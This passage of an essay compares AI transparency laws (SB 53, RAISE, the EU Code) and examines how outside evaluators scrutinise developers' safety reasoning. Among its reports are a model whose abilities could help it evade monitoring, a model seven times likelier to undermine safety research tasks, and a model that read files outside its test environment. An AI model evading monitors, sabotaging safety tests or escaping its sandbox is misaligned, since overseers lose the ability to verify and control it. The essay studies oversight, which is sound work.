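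If a change like Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for new biological weapons is material, the developer has to justify it publicly. But it doesn't have to rate its current models under both wordings.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This gives some protection against invented reasons, since a company could be liable if it wrote that an uplift trial had settled its decision when its leaders had ignored the trial. But a company that gives no reasons avoids this liability, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to write less.

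Similarly, a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A promise to treat any model that passes three of four tests as dangerous is easy to enforce, but a promise to consider the evidence as a whole is almost impossible to break. Without a minimum standard of detail, the law gives developers a reason to be vague, although the penalty may be too small to matter much. For a company that only just counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

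### Trusting and verifying

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind SB 53. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early could entrench ineffective rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The resulting evidence can inform later laws.

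This is a reasonable way to start when nobody knows which tests will still be useful in two years. But evidence about risks is easier to use when companies explain the reasoning behind their decisions. Suppose two companies report the same score on a hacking test, and one releases its model while the other doesn't. A legislator who knew only the scores and decisions would learn little about where to set a threshold. The study treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California must make early, and that choice would be a good opportunity to require an explicit decision rule.

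SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. An earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law doesn't. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the Commission's power to conduct its own evaluation of a model. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

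Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers aren't legally required to explain in them which evidence mattered most.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's governor signed an amendment in March 2026 that brought the act closer to California's SB 53, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that both states require large developers to publish frameworks explaining their approach to thresholds for catastrophic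 risk.

Explaining an approach to thresholds is different from explaining why a particular model is safe enough. The amendment was meant to align the two laws, so New York's probably doesn't add a general duty to give reasons for a conclusion. The two could still diverge in practice. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator may adopt rules to implement the law. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power, so New York may find it easier to specify how much a framework has to explain.

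### A public list of value judgements

Europe requires more justification than California, but Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that even the EU's Code of Practice leaves too much to companies. Companies must justify their criteria for accepting risk, but they decide what counts as an adequate justification and which of their other choices need one. Lena is most concerned about value judgements that look like technical decisions, because outsiders can't contest a choice if they don't realise one was made.

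Martino Lena's first example is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as correct answers, which reflects a view about whether overstating an ability is worse than missing it. The second is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, with its alignment as the main safeguard. In the third, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute before release, and days later its chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. She accepts that all these decisions may be defensible, but objects that safety depends on dozens of such decisions and that a general duty to disclose criteria for acceptable risk covers none of them.

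Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must describe in their Model Reports how they scored their tests, so the reports should mention how refusals were treated. A decline in how reliably a model's reasoning can be monitored is relevant to the safety margin, and the Code gives less legible reasoning as an example of information the AI Office may need. Signatories must also explain their choice of outside evaluators, but they don't have to explain why they preferred one scoring method to another or left out a particular evaluator. Most of what they do explain stays confidential, so the public can't contest it.

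Martino Lena proposes that the next version of the Code include a public taxonomy, which the AI Office would own and maintain. It would list the points in a model's life where value judgements are unavoidable, from identifying risks to monitoring it after release. Companies would place each of their decisions in the taxonomy and give the principles behind it. The regulator would specify where it wants a justification without prescribing the answer. It could then compare companies and ask those that regularly differ from the rest to explain why.

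An entry on the refusal adjustment might require a company to state whether it counts refusals as wrong, excludes them or counts them as correct, and why. Readers would then know which method the company chose, but not whether the choice affected its conclusion. It probably didn't affect Astra's biology rating. The taxonomy would be more useful if companies also had to state whether a reasonable alternative would have changed their conclusion.

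### Objections to the taxonomy

Christoph warns that European enforcement could produce paperwork that satisfies the law without providing useful safety information. A taxonomy could make this worse. If ten companies each filed four reports a year and explained 50 choices in each, the AI Office would receive 2,000 explanations a year, many probably copied from the previous report. The unit that supervises these models is small, according to Christoph. Requiring full explanations only for choices that could have changed a conclusion would reduce the work, but companies would have to test the alternatives honestly.

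Another danger is standardising too early. Companies may assume they needn't explain a choice that isn't in the official taxonomy, even though new kinds of test bring new choices. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended updating it regularly, for instance every two years. OpenAI replaced several of its most important biology tests in much less time. The AI Office could reduce this risk by updating the taxonomy separately and including an open category for choices it hadn't foreseen.

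Martino Lena's approach avoids part of the problem because it standardises the questions and leaves the answers to companies. But comparing companies could still push them towards the same answers. If only one developer counted refusals as correct, it would stand out and might switch to the usual method to avoid scrutiny, even if its own was more cautious. The regulator would have to make clear that using a different method isn't a fault.

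Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit what companies publish than to limit what they tell the AI Office, which already receives Model Reports almost entirely unredacted. The list of questions can be public without revealing anything about a company. Many of the answers could also be public, since competitors would gain little from knowing how a developer counts refusals or how many passes it requires. Details about training or how a developer gets a model's best performance are more sensitive. For those details, the EU could adopt California's rule that a company must publicly describe and justify what it redacts.

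Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a developer to say which indicators are decisive, though the AI Office may be able to infer them from a Model Report that gives precise tiers and margins.

| Regime | Results | Decision rule | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, documents for the AI Office | All relevant evaluation results, with scoring methods and samples | Measurable tiers or other criteria, and how the developer uses them | Why the rule is adequate, why this model's risk is acceptable and when that would no longer hold |
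| EU Code, public summaries | High-level description, where publication is necessary | Summary of the framework, where publication is necessary | No specific duty |
| California's SB 53 | Public summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Public description of the approach to thresholds and release decisions | Public reasons only for material changes to the framework and for redactions |
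| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public transparency report | Public explanation of the approach to thresholds | Probably no general duty, but a state office may adopt further rules |

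## Outside evaluators: who checks the reasoning behind a conclusion

The European Union's AI Office can require a developer to give its reasons in confidence, but most outside scrutiny comes from research groups and institutes that depend on the developer's cooperation. Some run their own tests on a model, some review the developer's argument with access to unpublished evidence, and others assess a report from its public text alone.

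Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 40 on a hacking test and is safe to release because the threshold is 50. A tester with better tools might get 55. A reviewer might learn that the threshold came from a quick poll of four employees. Someone comparing the report with the previous one might notice that the threshold used to be 35. Any of these discoveries would undermine the conclusion, but the tester could easily miss the poll, and the person comparing reports couldn't find the higher score.

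The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, expects outside assessments to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise. An assessment can do all three without examining the developer's decision rule.

### How outside tests enter a developer's conclusion

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra treats outside results differently in cybersecurity and biology. It lists tests by the security company Irregular among the expert-led assessments that informed the Critical cybersecurity rating. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any of the seven hardest. OpenAI bases the High biology rating on how many of four tests Astra passed, all of which OpenAI ran itself. It reports results from SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, separately and doesn't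 include them in that count.

One of the four tests uses SecureBio's virology questions, so SecureBio's and OpenAI's scores can be checked against each other. Excluding the questions it refused, Astra scored 57.8% in SecureBio's testing and about 60% in OpenAI's. Both scores are far above the 31% threshold, so a mistake in running the test is unlikely to have affected the rating. The comparison can't reveal a flaw in the questions, because both organisations used them.

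SecureBio also tested abilities closer to the Critical level, which concerns new biological threats. A helpful-only version of Astra rebuilt biological AI models from published papers and reached 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate designable proteins within the task's limits on time and computing power. OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight it gave these results when it placed Astra below Critical. The results may not have been alarming, but the card gives no thresholds for them, so readers can't tell what result from an outside evaluator would have raised the rating.

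The UK AI Security Institute ran four tests of abilities that affect Astra's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can work out what the model is doing. It concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But it didn't test whether Astra succeeds in evading monitoring, and it "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". It had little time, couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and warned that one estimate might be too high because Astra might have seen the problems in training.

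These limits make it harder to present a narrow finding as a general verdict. OpenAI's own tests also showed a decline in monitorability, and the company says it won't accept further decline beyond a threshold without new ways to demonstrate alignment. It doesn't state the threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether a worse result from the institute would have delayed the release.

METR came closer to assessing a conclusion in its work on Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and 10 business days of access to the model. METR then ran three tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 was much better than Anthropic's public models at speeding up the training of a small language model, but was below expert level in open-ended research and conceptual reasoning.

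METR concluded that the model probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because much of that work depends on judgement and offers little quick feedback. Readers can infer from this explanation which results mattered most. Expert-level scores in open-ended research and conceptual reasoning would have removed much of METR's reason for doubt, but an even faster training run probably wouldn't have.

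In the card's summary, Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. This is accurate, but readers could mistake it for an endorsement. METR states that it wasn't verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations, because METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic. If the 212 benchmark scores were misleading, both organisations could have drawn the same wrong conclusion from them.

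METR thought the result on training speed was consistent with an above-trend increase in some research abilities, although it suspected that Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. Anthropic saw no further acceleration in its capability index. Both could be right, since a jump in one skill may barely change an index of many benchmarks. Anthropic doesn't discuss how METR's observation affected its conclusion.

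Outside testers can also come across incidents. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and published it.

### Reviewing a developer's argument

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines a decisive piece of evidence for Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR obtained the survey questions, some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring and an internal review of the report.

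The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1%. METR considered this much too coarse to support a claim of very low risk, and recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

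Five of the 16 employees had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

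The follow-up may have been decisive for the survey, because without it nearly a third of the answers would have been above the lowest option. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also pointed out that Anthropic had contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 might also have misread the question, but in the opposite direction.

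METR rated Anthropic's reasoning for each claim separately from its own agreement with the claim.

| Anthropic's claim | Problems with the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 isn't close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant | Agrees |
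| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | None or minor | Agrees |

Of the four claims, METR was uncertain only about the second, the decision rule. Its main objection was that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for instance if models ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an argument for using AI research as an early warning for other fields. It still agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own evaluations.

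METR wrote a second version of the review, anticipating that Anthropic would correct its description of the missing answer. The correction resolved METR's complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence, but not the disagreement about how much a survey of 16 people should count. Anthropic's main evidence for Mythos 5.1 in September was daily use by staff. This may be richer than a survey, but it gives a reviewer less to check because there is no number of respondents or list of questions.

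Anthropic had also shared unredacted material for earlier reviews of its arguments about sabotage by AI models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it provided both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had revised it in the meantime. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in places.

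METR has also written its own risk assessment instead of reviewing a developer's. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but they learn whether an evaluator that saw the redacted material considered it important.

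### Reading the public text alone

The *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses documentation without testing any models. CAISS, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers looked at how transparent the reporting was and how much of it outsiders could verify.

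They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. The same was true of other developers. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about rival models and about contamination, but a comparison over time showed that it had stopped disclosing some details of contamination.

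CAISS also criticised the card's emphasis. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test its behaviour. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic reported all this, but under a headline that CAISS considered reassuring. CAISS called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

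This is a fair criticism of the headline, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to release the model. A sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Even with the exact rates, a critic would need to know how much weight Anthropic gave this result against others that improved. Outside testers found the problem and readers noticed how little prominence it had, but someone would have had to review the argument to judge how the problem affected the decision.

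However, reading the text is the only one of the three jobs that needs no permission. Reed and colleagues took this approach when they scored reports against STREAM. The approach's main weakness is that readers must assume the developer hasn't hidden the most damaging facts. Mowshowitz stated this assumption when he found Anthropic's August risk report moderately reassuring overall, presuming that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". METR, which had seen the redacted passages, later said that the public version understated how much AI research was accelerating.

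### What evaluators' standards ask about reasons

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard for outside evaluation called AEF-1, which was new in early July 2026 according to *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026). Its full title refers to "minimum operating conditions", and it mostly concerns the circumstances in which evaluators work, such as their access, independence and control over the analysis.

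SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard and adds further rules. It discloses which versions of a model it tested, with which tools and for how long. It also keeps a private set of questions for each evaluation to check whether a developer's model does suspiciously well on the shared ones.

Two of SecureBio's rules help readers decide how much confidence to place in a finding. SecureBio states how insufficient access probably affected its judgement of the risk, and whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also keeps control of the interpretation in its own reports, so a developer can't rewrite it.

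The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in guidance published by ISED, asks evaluators to explain why they ran an evaluation, which uses of the model it covers and why they chose particular metrics. For example, someone who tests a model with one attempt per question should make clear that the result may not apply to a criminal who tries hundreds of times. The guidance also distinguishes the public from trusted bodies such as governments, and from developers, who may need more detail to fix a problem.

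These are good questions to ask about a single measurement, but they don't establish how much weight it should have relative to other measurements. Neither SecureBio's principles nor the Canadian guidance includes an equivalent of STREAM's falsification condition. An evaluator could add one in a sentence. For example, SecureBio could state before testing what success rate in protein design would lead it to recommend stronger safeguards. The developer could still disagree, but would find it harder to describe a result above that rate as merely consistent with its own view.

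The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, comes closest to asking for such a comparison. It recommends that companies employ several evaluation organisations, whose evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Companies should also encourage these organisations to publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. Readers could then concentrate on the evidence that the two sides weighed differently.

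### Time and permission to publish

AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five for Astra, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four business days, or six calendar days. In April, it had eight calendar days for GPT-5.5 (SecureBio, 2026). METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, half of what AEF-1 suggests.

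A short testing period weakens reassuring findings most, because the testers may not have had time to find the right tools or instructions. An evaluator that runs out of time should therefore limit the scope of those findings, as the UK institute did when it declined to make a general claim.

Reviewing an argument takes longer still. METR began its review of the section on automated research on March 6 and sent the final versions to Anthropic on April 27, when Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for months. The delay gave METR more evidence about the model, but a review that ends after the release can't stop it. A developer that wanted its reasoning checked before release could send a reviewer its decision rule and planned thresholds before the test results were ready.

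Companies have also controlled what evaluators publish. A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information from METR's review and to veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review never appeared. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of an earlier evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

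A developer's veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published word is true. If developers allowed nine favourable reviews and blocked a tenth that found a serious error, the public would see only the favourable ones. SecureBio addresses this by refusing to let developers redact results to conceal unfavourable findings. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's, as with its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

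### Payment, jobs and future access

On September 29, 2026, President Trump presented a voluntary agreement signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. The companies promised to monitor their systems' abilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the companies' plans left open who would pay the evaluators, what access they would have and to whom they would report. A company could probably keep this promise even if its evaluator never examined its reasons for releasing a model.

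Evaluators have a conflict of interest when the companies they assess pay them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that small evaluators can become dependent on these companies. They compare this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out payments that depend on the findings and other significant business between the evaluator and the company.

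Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, announced in mid-September as the field's first embedded evaluation, appears to break the condition on other business. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's AI tools, NPR reports. The companies didn't address the potential conflict in their press releases. Accenture's findings won't necessarily be biased, but an unfavourable one could cost it more than the evaluation contract.

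Refusing payment doesn't remove every incentive. METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also works in a research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Readers can discount a finding because of such disclosures, but they can't determine from them how large the discount should be.

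In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 is far too lenient about such ties. He says its checks miss recent employment at an AI company, past consulting and pending job offers. It also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and doesn't expressly prevent a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Evaluators can reply that their field is small. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. The field's size is a good reason not to ban everyone with a connection to the industry, but it does little to justify leaving a job offer undisclosed.

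Bak-Coleman also warns that a company may deny evaluators who criticise it access to its next model without having to give a reason, a problem that disclosure can't solve. This pressure is probably greatest on those who review a developer's argument, because they need confidential documents as well as the model. Employees who help evaluators may feel it too. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and two of them believed their communication with outside evaluators was the reason. OpenAI disputed this and said they had violated its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC.

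The remedy would be to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Whoever chose the evaluators would also have to decide which of the three jobs to commission. A law that required only independent testing would give the public more reliable scores but could leave developers as free as before to interpret them.
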